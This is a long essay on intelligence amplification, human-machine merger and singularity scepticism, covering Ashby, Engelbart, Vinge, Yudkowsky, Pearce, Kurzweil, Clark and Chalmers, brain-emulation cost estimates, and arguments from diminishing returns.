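W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote about amplifying intelligence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He thought that solving a problem was largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. Almost every puzzle in a puzzle book requires the reader to pick one element from a set, and many intelligence tests measure the same ability. If intellectual power is only the power to select, people can amplify it, because they can amplify selection. Suppose a factory owner picks one good manager from ten applicants. With that choice she arranges for thousands of later ones, many of which she could not have made herself. Ashby's own example was the genes, which form a brain that grows into something better than they could have specified in detail.

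This argument doesn't require the result to include a human. Ashby imagined a talking black box that kept solving hard problems correctly, and thought we could hardly deny that it behaved intelligently. His amplifier anticipated AI as much as enhanced humans. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was more specific in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He admitted that this symbiosis did not exist yet, but hoped that before many years people would couple brains and computers very tightly, and that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

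*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) turned this hope into a research programme. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote the report for the US Air Force. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. This included faster understanding and solutions, but also some understanding of situations that had been too complex before, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. Speed alone would give only what Vinge later called weak superhumanity. The other gains come nearer to the strong kind, although Engelbart had in mind the ordinary work of diplomats, scientists and lawyers.

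He divided the means of augmentation into four classes:

- artifacts, the physical objects with which people handle things and symbols;
- language, which includes the concepts people use to divide up the world;
- methodology, the procedures by which they organise their work;
- training, which makes them skilled enough to use the rest.

A person with all our inborn abilities, but from a society without cars or libraries, cannot drive through traffic or request a library book. He can learn to do both, but only through training in small steps that build on each other. Engelbart therefore doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. He saw no reason why a concerted effort should not bring gains comparable to those in travel since the days of horses and sailing ships.

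As an example, he described an architect working at a screen about three feet across, with a computer that acts as her "clerk" but leaves all the judgement to her. She sketches a building into a hillside and the computer redraws the view. When she checks whether the windows will dazzle drivers on the road above, the computer calculates that one of them will, between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

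Engelbart's strategy matters more to the singularity than the screen does. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using the increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones, so he wanted the first prototype to help computer programmers. His laboratory built such a system and used it for its own work, with the computer mouse as one by-product. Engelbart had described people using better tools to build better tools three years before Good described machines that design better machines.

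This loop leaves the brain itself unchanged. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, granted that people learn and that one discovery helps them make others. But he denied that this was self-improvement in the strong sense, because nobody has rewritten the brain that makes the discoveries, and it is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. In that time, people have gone from stone tools to microprocessors. This progress is good evidence for the power of Engelbart's four means, but it gives little support for a runaway, since it took ten thousand years and hardly anyone thinks that today's people are superhuman.

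### Vinge's easier road

Vinge took up the tool-builders' tradition in 1993 and claimed more for it. He argued that every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on was in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. He thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. This point is weaker than it seems, because the tests were made for people without computers. A perfect score would show that the person and computer together exceed the test's scale, but not by how much, or that they could invent anything beyond human reach.

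His main argument was that IA is very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Someone extending a human mind starts with one that works, and doesn't have to find out what human beings really are and then build a machine that is all of that. He offered two precedents, which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive, crystalline kind, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms drive evolution. Margulis's case is more comforting because, if Cairns-Smith was right, the adjunct thrived while the crystalline life did not, and people in IA are in the position of the crystals.

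Most of the projects Vinge proposed require no physical intervention in the brain. One concerned hill climbing, a kind of search in which a program makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that improve it. He wanted displays and controls that would let people steer the search by intuition. In art, he hoped for a real merging of the machine's graphics with the artist's taste, not just a saving of labour. He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer, which might help IA as admitting computers had helped AI. He also wanted interfaces that people could use away from a desk, and decision-support programs that took guidance from their users, because he found the existing programs too much like oracles.

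Vinge also wanted office networks to make a team more effective than its members, and thought of the team as a "combination organism" that would need its own rules of order. The software might, for example, keep the group's attention on its task and separate a member's expertise from his ego. He meant this only for working teams, since in politics such a system would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules. But he saw the fastest progress in the internet, and thought it might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of the essay, omits that prediction, perhaps only to save space.

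The projects that connect computers directly to the nervous system are the most ambitious and test Vinge's premise best. Engineers could already make devices that pass signals between nerves and silicon, and artificial limbs gave them a commercial reason to do so. Vinge thought a slow link to the brain might be feasible. The brain is so good at learning that the electrodes might not have to reach exactly the right neurons, and even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision, and researchers would first have to understand the fine structure of the visual system. Vinge judged the problem "vastly more intractable" if the connection had to add to the brain's existing pathways instead of using one.

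The slow link builds on a mind that already works, because the brain does the adapting. The fast link requires detailed knowledge of how the brain works, yet enhancing humans was supposed to be easier partly because it didn't require such knowledge. To get around this, Vinge proposed placing electrodes in animal embryos while their brains were still forming, so that the brains could again do the adapting. He expected no intelligence amplification in the first years, but thought the work might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

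### Brains were not built for upgrading

Yudkowsky attacked the premise directly. He chose a deliberately extreme plan, in which researchers scan a person into a computer neuron by neuron and then upgrade the copy until it is far more intelligent than any human, all before anyone has built an AI. He argued that each part of the plan requires technology that would make AI easier:

- To simulate a biological brain faithfully, with all its accidents, a computer would need far more power than the brain itself has.
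- A scanner good enough for the job would have given researchers detailed pictures of working neural circuits for some years beforehand, and they would have learned from them.
- To make the copy more intelligent, they would have to understand the brain's high-level functions and how each contributes to intelligence.

People with that much computing power and knowledge would probably have built an AI already. Yudkowsky compared the plan to scaling up a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but it is easier than enlarging a bird, which would still require learning aerodynamics.

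He also thought the brain was poorly suited to modification. Natural selection adapted its parts to work together within narrow limits, and even a change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can bring on schizophrenia or other disorders. Someone made much more intelligent might not stay sane, and the danger grows the further the brain gets from its evolved design.

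The comparison with the bird proves less than it seems to. Uploads are a form of strong AI, so the argument about scanning and simulating does not apply to people who keep their brains. The claim that nobody can improve a mind without understanding it does apply to them, but natural selection is a counterexample, because it turned an ape's brain into ours although no understanding was involved. This shows that the narrow limits can move if enough small changes happen together. However, natural selection took millions of years and discarded its failures, and no decent programme of human enhancement could work that way.

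Vinge and Yudkowsky also both assumed that whoever builds an AI must first understand intelligence. Machine learning weakens that assumption because it leaves much of the result to training. This damages Vinge's argument more than Yudkowsky's, because if engineers can produce intelligence without first finding out what we really are, the main reason for calling IA easier no longer holds.

Yudkowsky also argued that raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is very different from raising a Nobel laureate to something beyond human. Caffeine may sharpen some people, but it will not make them more intelligent than Einstein. If an enhancement does not raise the upper limit of human intelligence, one might as well find a very intelligent person who already exists to solve the hardest problems. He is right that such an enhancement would not produce the first superhuman mind, but it could still speed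 up research by adding many able people, who might find one that would.

He did not claim any of this made enhancement impossible. He had considered both fields at the start of his career, and chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement beyond the human level to arrive in time to matter. He feared the biology would take too long, regulators would not allow the experiments, and enhanced people would still need years to learn their trade. He wrote that he was not strongly confident in his conclusion, and might switch jobs if someone found a technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough.

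### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce is more hopeful about rewriting the brain. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes people who edit their own genes, become better at editing them and then edit them again. Pearce calls them "recursively self-improving organic robots", presenting them as direct competitors to the self-improving programs of the machine view.

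Pearce distinguished between two kinds of genetic change. The first, germline editing, alters an embryo, and the child passes the change on. He expected parents to choose genes for higher intelligence and their children to design still more intelligent children, until the line reached superintelligence. But he conceded that the gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", and that this would not be a "BioSingularity". Chalmers's illustrative figures give a similar range. With 25 years to a generation, his 49 steps of 10 per cent would take 1,225 years, and his seven doublings would take 175.

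Pearce therefore relied mainly on somatic editing, which changes the cells of someone already alive. Users would start with single genes, move on to clusters and eventually change hundreds at once. They would grow new neurons from stem cells and might enlarge their skulls to make room, since an adult's head no longer has to fit through a birth canal. Unlike the effects of drugs, he argued, genetic changes last, so each round of editing could build on the one before.

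Pearce's most concrete example comes from mice. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagined a person who makes the same change and offsets the pain with a variant of another gene, SCN9A, that raises the pain threshold. That correction may have effects of its own, and he acknowledged that the factors to consider would soon multiply. The example supports the modest claim that a single genetic change can improve learning in a mammal, but it also supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that the parts of a brain are hard to change one at a time.

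Pearce's answer to the complexity was "narrow" AI, meaning programs that are good at particular tasks but lack general intelligence. These programs would simulate a proposed edit, adjust it and run the simulations again. With user-friendly software, only a small fraction of users would have to master the genetic code itself.

Pearce also had his own reason for wanting biological successors. He held that digital computers have made no progress towards consciousness, and that consciousness is essential to how organisms think. Without it, he thought, machines would lack the "full-spectrum" superintelligence that enhanced people could have. But if intelligence means what a system can do, this supports his case only if there is some task that an unconscious machine cannot learn.

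### Three premises

Engelbart, Vinge and Pearce each supply part of an argument that enhanced humans would be sufficient for a runaway. In full it needs three premises:

1. People can repeat enhancement, so that someone who has already gained from it, or her children, can gain again.
2. Enhanced people improve the method by enough to keep the gains from dying away.
3. No step requires a machine that is itself strong AI.

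Tools are the easiest to improve repeatedly, because people can replace their software every few years without waiting for a new generation to grow up. Germline changes require that wait. Pearce himself noted that randomised trials of somatic edits in long-lived humans would also take decades, and that proper trials may be close to impossible because no two people, apart from identical twins, have the same genes. If every round of editing waited 20 years for its results, 49 rounds would take 980 years, not much better than the germline. The speed of the biointelligence explosion comes almost entirely from skipping the trials. Pearce accepted this, and expected ethics committees to reject most proposals and individuals to experiment on themselves anyway, with some being harmed. A few reckless people might well do so, but 49 untested edits in a row seem unlikely to all succeed, since each has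 to work in a brain that all the earlier ones have altered.

Whether enhanced people would improve the method depends on what they are better at. Engelbart's programmers have an advantage because their tools make them better at making such tools. A gene that improves memory would help a geneticist learn genetics, but she would still have to work out which gene to change next. Some help with improving the method is also not enough. The table shows what happens to a chain that starts with a gain of 10 per cent, assuming for now that intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

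| Size of each later gain | After 10 rounds | After 49 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 per cent | 2.59 times the start | 107 times | None |
| Nine-tenths of the gain before | 1.88 times | 2.64 times | 2.65 times |
| Half of the gain before | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

If each gain is only a tenth smaller than the one before, the chain never reaches three times its starting point, let alone a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to machines, which is why Chalmers needed his proportionality thesis. But software developers can try many other kinds of change when one stops producing gains, while anyone editing a living brain has to keep its owner alive and sane throughout. Engelbart addressed the problem of shrinking gains for tools. He expected any one improvement to set off others in language, methods and training, and the gains to continue until dozens of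 disciplines had come to a standstill. No one has shown that improving the brain itself would set off a comparable chain.

The condition that the loop run without strong AI is the hardest to meet for long. As tools improve, they do more of the work. Engelbart's computer draws, looks things up and calculates glare. A later one might propose the building, and one later still might design its own successor. At that point the partnership is certainly more capable than a person alone, but the gain no longer comes from the human. Engelbart's strategy of always taking the quickest gain gives its users no reason to stop before then.

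Gene editing meets the same difficulty when it relies on simulations. A program that predicts how a changed protein folds, or how a cell responds, is narrow AI. But Pearce's editors need to know whether a change will make a person think better, without waiting decades to find out. They could compare the genes and abilities of a great many living people. This requires no simulated mind, but it reveals little about genes that nobody has ever carried, which are presumably the ones that matter for going beyond the human range. They could also simulate the altered brain in enough detail to see how well it thinks, but a simulation that good is a whole brain emulation, and therefore strong AI. Narrow AI could perhaps guide the early rounds of editing, but later the editors would probably have to choose between slow trials on people and strong AI.

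Pearce suspected that the contrast between biological and artificial superintelligence was a "false dichotomy". The enhanced people he described have web-connected chips in their heads that supply formal knowledge on demand. He expected humanity to live in symbiosis with AI and then change into something else, rather than be replaced by AI.

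## The case that the two routes merge

Like Pearce, other writers on the singularity doubt that AI and augmentation are separate routes. They expect people to build machines into their own minds, or to network with machines so closely that nobody could tell which part had done the thinking. If they are right, the first superhuman mind would be partly human and partly machine, and neither part would be superhuman on its own.

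### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known account of such a merger in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and brain scanning to improve with it, until engineers could copy the brain's methods. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, so that judges could not tell its conversation from a person's. The technology for uploading would arrive by about 2040, and the Singularity in 2045. But people would mostly change gradually, as microscopic robots, or nanobots, connected their neurons to computers and the non-biological share of their thinking rose each year. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, Kurzweil kept the 2029 and 2045 dates. He expected people to start linking their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and eventually to multiply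 their intelligence millions of times.

On this timetable, human-level AI arrives 16 years before the Singularity. Kurzweil called strong AI the most important development of the century and did not offer the merger as a substitute for it. If better machines soon followed those of 2029 and took over research, the Singularity, by Vinge's definition, could begin before most people had any machinery in their heads. The merger mostly describes what happens to people once such machines exist.

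The case also depends on nanobots, which are much further from being built than the computers. Kurzweil expected them to scan brains from the inside during the 2020s, but nobody has built one that can, and AI has meanwhile advanced without them. The neuroscientist David J. Linden objected that the spaces in the brain are too small for nanobots to move through, and that Kurzweil had confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it.

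### People as the source of goals

In Vinge's 2010 paraphrase, the science fiction writer David Brin suggested that the computers in a merged mind would form a "neo-neocortex" that supplies processing power on any scale. The organic part would supply what people have always been good at, which is wanting things and setting goals.

The name suggests a precedent in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. The neocortex does much of what we call thinking, but it works alongside older structures that handle hunger, fear and sleep. Those structures kept those functions, and people still use some of their most sophisticated reasoning to get food and sex. A more powerful layer on top of the neocortex might serve us in the same way. However, the neocortex could not remove the parts beneath it, while engineers could build the new layer without attaching it to a brain.

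Goals are also hard to separate from thinking. Someone who tells a machine to cure Alzheimer's disease has set a goal, but somebody still has to decide which theories to test, how much risk patients should bear and when to give up. Such choices make up much of research, and they require intelligence. If the person makes them all, her pace and judgement limit the partnership, but if she leaves them to the machine, she contributes only the original goal. Brin's arrangement might preserve human purposes, but it doesn't make human intelligence a necessary part of the result.

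### Networks, Digital Gaia and the Global Brain

The two routes could also merge in groups of people connected by computers. In 1993 Vinge gave the example of Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators had not been able to turn for help to its "group mind", the pooled knowledge of its users. Vinge also expected AI research to find uses in IA and vice versa, and he proposed composite systems that would rely on living things for abilities engineers did not yet understand well enough to build.

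In *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested a reason networks might improve faster than individuals. To think together, people have to put their thoughts into words or symbols, which computers can process, while the thoughts inside one person's head aren't accessible in this way. Google, for example, extracts information from the links people have placed between web pages. His other examples include Linux, Wikipedia and a chess match in which Garry Kasparov played against the world. In each case, a group did something its members could not have done alone. But groups had been doing that long before computers, and a very useful search engine is still far from a superhuman mind.

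Digital Gaia is a stranger kind of merger, because in his 2010 notes Vinge placed its networked devices "in ourselves and all our artifacts". He pointed to Karl Schroeder's novel *The Sunless Countries*, in which dust motes can evolve an aircraft on the spot when asked for one. People could carry parts of such a system in their bodies without doing any of its thinking, and if it became superhuman that way, it would be an unfamiliar form of strong AI.

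The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued in "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" (2012), a reply to Chalmers, that superhuman intelligence could emerge only as a distributed, self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. In his view, intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange with the outside world through the senses and through action. A program that improved itself inside a closed box would be like a brain in a vat, and could not reach superhuman intelligence by thinking alone.

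His premise is more convincing than his conclusion. Science needs experiments, and a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours would still have to wait for cells to divide. That is good reason to think that a superhuman mind would need some sort of body, and probably many, and that physical processes would limit its speed. But machines can have cameras, robots and laboratories of their own, so the argument does not show that any of the bodies have to be human. People are indispensable to such a network for as long as they do most of the physical work, which they do now because present-day robots are limited.

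### Eden's two singularities

Amnon Eden, writing for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, came to nearly the opposite view in *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), after almost a decade of work on the subject. He found that careful accounts of the singularity all involve superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity beyond which people cannot foresee events. But he concluded that they describe two very different scenarios. In one, software becomes superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging biology with technology, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden blamed much of the confusion in public debate on people who mixed up the two.

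Eden is right that the scenarios begin differently, and a reader who mistakes a warning about software for one about brain implants will misunderstand both. But he sorts the scenarios partly by how they turn out. He cites Kurzweil for the human scenario, although in Kurzweil's account human-level machines come first. Eden also writes that a superintelligence might be lethally indifferent to ordinary people whether it is artificial, posthuman or alien. If so, a singularity can be a human one without having a good outcome.

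Vinge also did not treat the scenarios as mutually exclusive. He called them a race, and borrowed Pearce's question of whether our successors will be our descendants. But the two routes are less separate than a race implies, because better programs give people better tools, which help them write better programs. In 2010 Vinge asked what would happen if most or all of the paths succeeded. He compared the result to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. The open question was whether many kinds of mind would develop or the first to arrive would block the rest. If many kinds did develop, AI and augmentation would neither merge completely nor leave a single winner.

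### What counts as artificial

Part of the disagreement concerns where a person's mind ends. In a 1998 paper, Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is literally part of his mind, an idea known as the extended mind. Their conditions were that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking them.

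Chalmers counted people with implants or technologically extended minds as artificial. His rough test for "biological" was whether a part is based on DNA. He measured intelligence against the humans of his own time. Without that fixed baseline, "human level" would rise as people were enhanced, and no human could ever exceed it.

Suppose two patients have the same brain damage. Surgeons give one a graft of laboratory-grown neurons and the other a chip, and both end up equally far beyond the abilities of any human who has ever lived. Under Chalmers's stipulation, the patient with the chip is an AI+. The patient with the graft is wholly biological, and Chalmers left it unclear whether such a person should count as AI at all. The two are classified differently despite having the same abilities and the same effect on the world. Chalmers was open about making the stipulation to simplify an argument,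 so this is not a fault in it. But it means that "AI+ came first" could be true on his terms in a world where nobody had built a machine that thinks for itself.

If notebooks can be parts of minds, then many people in 2010 already had technologically extended minds, and the human baseline at the time included them. A new device would have to take someone past the best human with a notebook, library and search engine, which is harder than surpassing the best unaided brain.

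### Five cases

The table applies three tests to cases between a plain human and a plain machine. Strong AI cannot include a human, and Vinge's Singularity requires a superhuman mind that also drives progress.

| Case | Is it strong AI? | Is it AI+ for Chalmers? | Would it meet Vinge's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist with a workstation | No | Only if the computer is part of her mind and takes her past the human baseline | Not with the workstations of 1993 |
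| A person with a cognitive implant | No | Yes, if she is intelligent enough | Yes, if she also transforms progress |
| A team in which the AI does nearly all the thinking | The team is not, but the AI in it may be | Yes, if the AI alone is intelligent enough | Yes, on the same condition as the implant |
| A whole brain emulation | Yes | Not through speed alone | Possibly, as weak superhumanity |
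| A network of people and machines | No | Unclear | Only if the network counts as one intelligence |

Vinge expected a scientist with a workstation to get perfect test scores, but no Singularity followed. Either test scores are a poor measure of superhumanity, or a slightly superhuman mind is not enough to cause a Singularity. Whether the scientist counts as an AI+ depends on details that seem irrelevant. If she carries her computer everywhere and trusts it blindly, it may meet Otto's conditions. If it stays on her desk and she checks its results, it fails them, though her science would probably be better.

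The stipulation makes the person with an implant artificial by definition. Without it, she is the clearest example of how a Singularity could happen without strong AI. The main uncertainty is whether an implant could raise her intelligence that far, or would only give her a faster connection to a computer she could have used by hand.

A team with a human in it is not strong AI, even if she only switches the machine on. But that alone doesn't show that the human route succeeded, so it helps to compare the team with what each member can do alone. Suppose the team solves 95 of 100 hard problems. If the machine alone solves 94, it did nearly all the work and may well be strong AI. If the machine alone solves 40 and the human alone solves 50, the team has an ability that neither member has, and "merger" is a fair description.

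This is more complicated if a human sets the goals, as Brin proposed, because without her the machine would have no goals and might solve nothing. In that case, one can replace her with someone of ordinary intelligence instead of removing her. If the results stay the same, the team needed only a person of ordinary intelligence.

A brain emulation that works as well as the brain it copies is strong AI. Chalmers assumed that speed and intelligence are different things, so an emulated physicist who runs a million times faster is AI but not AI+. For Vinge, the same physicist is weakly superhuman and would probably burn out within weeks, but two weeks at that speed amount to about 38,000 years of thought. That could be enough to transform physics, so a mind that never exceeds human intelligence by Chalmers's measure might still bring about much of what Vinge described.

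In his 2005 talk, Vinge called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If that were enough, Damien Sullivan would be right that the Singularity has already happened. So a network has to do more than outperform its members to count as the Singularity. It might have to pursue aims of its own, or make discoveries that no member could follow even afterwards. Chalmers's labels don't help here, because he applied them to individual minds with artificial parts, not to societies. Networks are the case in which people could most easily agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the Singularity had occurred.

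### How to copy a brain

Of the five, whole brain emulation has the most definite technical plan. It aims for more than a program that behaves like a person. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the physician Max Schons, who led a recent survey of the field, explained that an emulation replicates the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour in the first place. The work has three stages:

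1. **Scan.** Researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. They also have to record living neurons at work, because a picture of a connection does not fully show how it behaves.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and produces a connectome, a map of the brain's wiring. People then check the map for places where the software lost a branch or joined two cells that do not touch.
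3. **Simulate.** A computer represents the cells and connections as equations and calculates how activity spreads among them. Researchers compare the results with recordings from real brains and correct the model.

No one yet knows how much detail the model needs. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* defines an emulation as a model that aims to match a brain's parts and their causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Modeling only which neurons fire and when would be a much smaller task than also modeling the chemistry inside each cell.

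*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by Schons and finalized in January 2026, found that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. According to the project's short summary, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the main obstacle is a lack of good experimental data, rather than computers or algorithms. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, but nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single cells, not even that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons.

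Mapping the brain's wiring has become much cheaper. It cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and the summary projects about $1 by 2030, which would put a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons at about $86 billion. Reaching that price depends mostly on checking the maps with less human labour. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reported a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging it would take twenty electron microscopes five years and cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The total is $100–300 per neuron, nearly all of it for proofreading. Better AI is the obvious way to reduce that cost, so progress towards copying human minds depends partly on progress in AI.

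According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, models of small brains with under a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies, could plausibly arrive within the decade, for at most a few hundred million dollars each. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many. For mammals, physical limits on recording will probably force researchers to extrapolate much of the brain's activity from partial data. That might be good enough for a working human-like mind, but it is less promising for somebody who hopes to wake up in a computer as herself, because researchers may have had to guess some of the details that make her who she is.

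According to the summary, a human project would come "in about a decade or more", cost more than $10 billion and involve a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Kurzweil's date of about 2040 for uploading would then leave only a few years between the start of serious work and success. Emulation could still bridge the two routes, but at the current rate it seems more likely to arrive after other kinds of strong AI, and with their help, than to make them unnecessary.

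### A passing stage?

The main objection to the merger view is that the human and machine parts grow at different rates. If a person and a machine start as equal contributors, and the machine's contribution doubles every year while hers stays the same, she contributes 3 per cent of the total after five years, 0.1 per cent after ten, and about one part in a billion after 30. Kurzweil reached a similar ratio in 2005, when he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He called the result human, but on his figures the biological part would be almost nothing.

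This assumes that the contributions simply add up. If the machine cannot proceed without the human, her share stays important, but then she slows it down. Let h be the fraction of the original work that only she can do, and let the machine do everything else m times faster. The partnership as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

If the human partner keeps a tenth of the work, the speedup never exceeds 10, however fast the machine becomes, and if she keeps a hundredth, the limit is 100. To match the million-fold speed of Vinge's imprisoned mind, she could keep at most a millionth, or about half a minute of a year's work. Her part either hardly matters or slows the rest, and in both cases anyone competing with other such partnerships has a reason to leave her out.

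People might still accept a slower partnership in exchange for control, if slower partnerships could survive the competition. In 2010, Vinge offered a different reason for keeping humans. Higher forms of life depend on the rest of the living world, and he thought machines might have incurable deficiencies compared with biological life. Even if they had none, a disaster could strike any kind of mind, so it would be prudent to keep humans as an "all-purpose backup". That is a reason for people to survive, but as a backup they would take no part in the work until something else failed.

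People could also expand the human part by gradually replacing it, as Chalmers suggested, though that path ends in strong AI. Vinge thought that anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to grow anyway, because after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. But he wondered what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have with the original mind, even though it would contain everything the original had been. Someone who went through this gradually might still see the process as her own enhancement.

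## The case that neither route ends in a singularity

Those who expect a Singularity, whether from machines, enhanced people or both, assume that intelligence can rise far above today's human level. Critics doubt this. Many accept that machines may one day match people and that people may become somewhat more intelligent, but they expect later gains to slow or stop, whether machines or people make them.

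### How Vinge thought it might fail

Vinge had described one sign of failure in 1993, when he wrote that hardware would stop improving if nobody could automate its design. In 2005 he proposed a rule that might explain such a failure. Moore's law is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, offered a "counterpoint" in the spirit of Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will. He conjectured that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, S, grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware, H:

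S = k log H

Here k is a constant. If hardware improves a thousandfold, from a million units of power to a billion, the base-10 logarithm rises from 6 to 9, so the software gets only 50% better. Another thousandfold improvement raises the logarithm from 9 to 12, a gain of only a third.

Vinge (2007) offered no data for the rule, but in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* he described what might follow if it held. Software projects would fail so badly that their owners had to abandon them. Customers would stop asking for faster chips, since nobody could write programs that made good use of them, and manufacturers would slow down. Moore's law would then end even though chips had not reached a physical limit. Research on new materials would also stagnate, partly for lack of better computers. Memory chips would improve the longest because they are simple and regular, so people would have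 excellent entertainment and enormous databases they couldn't properly use. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wondering where the Singularity was. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

Such a failure would hurt intelligence amplification as much as AI, because both depend on software. Biology would be less affected, though Vinge suspected that its databases would fill up faster than anyone could analyse them.

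The philosopher David Thorstad presents some evidence for a rule of this kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

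But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means scoring about ten times as much as the opponent, and an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent. The same games show linear progress in rating and exponential progress in odds, so the survey doesn't settle how much the extra ability is worth. That depends on what a slightly better system can do that its predecessor couldn't.

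### Gains that shrink

As the figures for a chain of enhanced people showed, gains that start at 10 per cent and halve each time never add up to more than about 21 per cent:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Drew McDermott objected that an intelligence explosion could reach a limit in the same way. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step, which rules out such a series. His logic is right, but the argument then depends on whether there is a minimum, which his proportionality thesis was meant to establish. He also suggested that when one method can't be improved much further, a more intelligent system might find a different method with a higher limit.

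How fast the gains from each round of improvement shrink can matter more than whether their total has a limit. If ability rises by 10 per cent in the first round, then by a half of that percentage, a third, a quarter and so on, it grows without limit. But it would take more than 600 rounds to double the original ability, and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to reach the hundredfold increase that Chalmers suggested for superintelligence.

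Thorstad argues that returns to research shrink in most fields, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. His most relevant example is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that keeping chips improving on schedule took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

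This may explain the sign of failure Vinge described. Eighteenfold growth in 43 years means research effort doubled roughly every ten years, and the supply of human researchers can't keep doubling forever. If machines couldn't do some of the design work, hardware progress would eventually slow.

Thorstad also argues that the easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who is working on it, so machine researchers would face the same decline. The same must be true of researchers with enhanced brains, even though they might make discoveries that nobody else could.

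In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed treating the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

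In the case Yudkowsky called the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log(w), and if it reinvests that, log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In the world he imagined for this case, millions of artificial von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Attempts to enhance people with genes, drugs or implants fail for the same reason as AI self-improvement: most intelligence is either impossible to reproduce or not worth reproducing.

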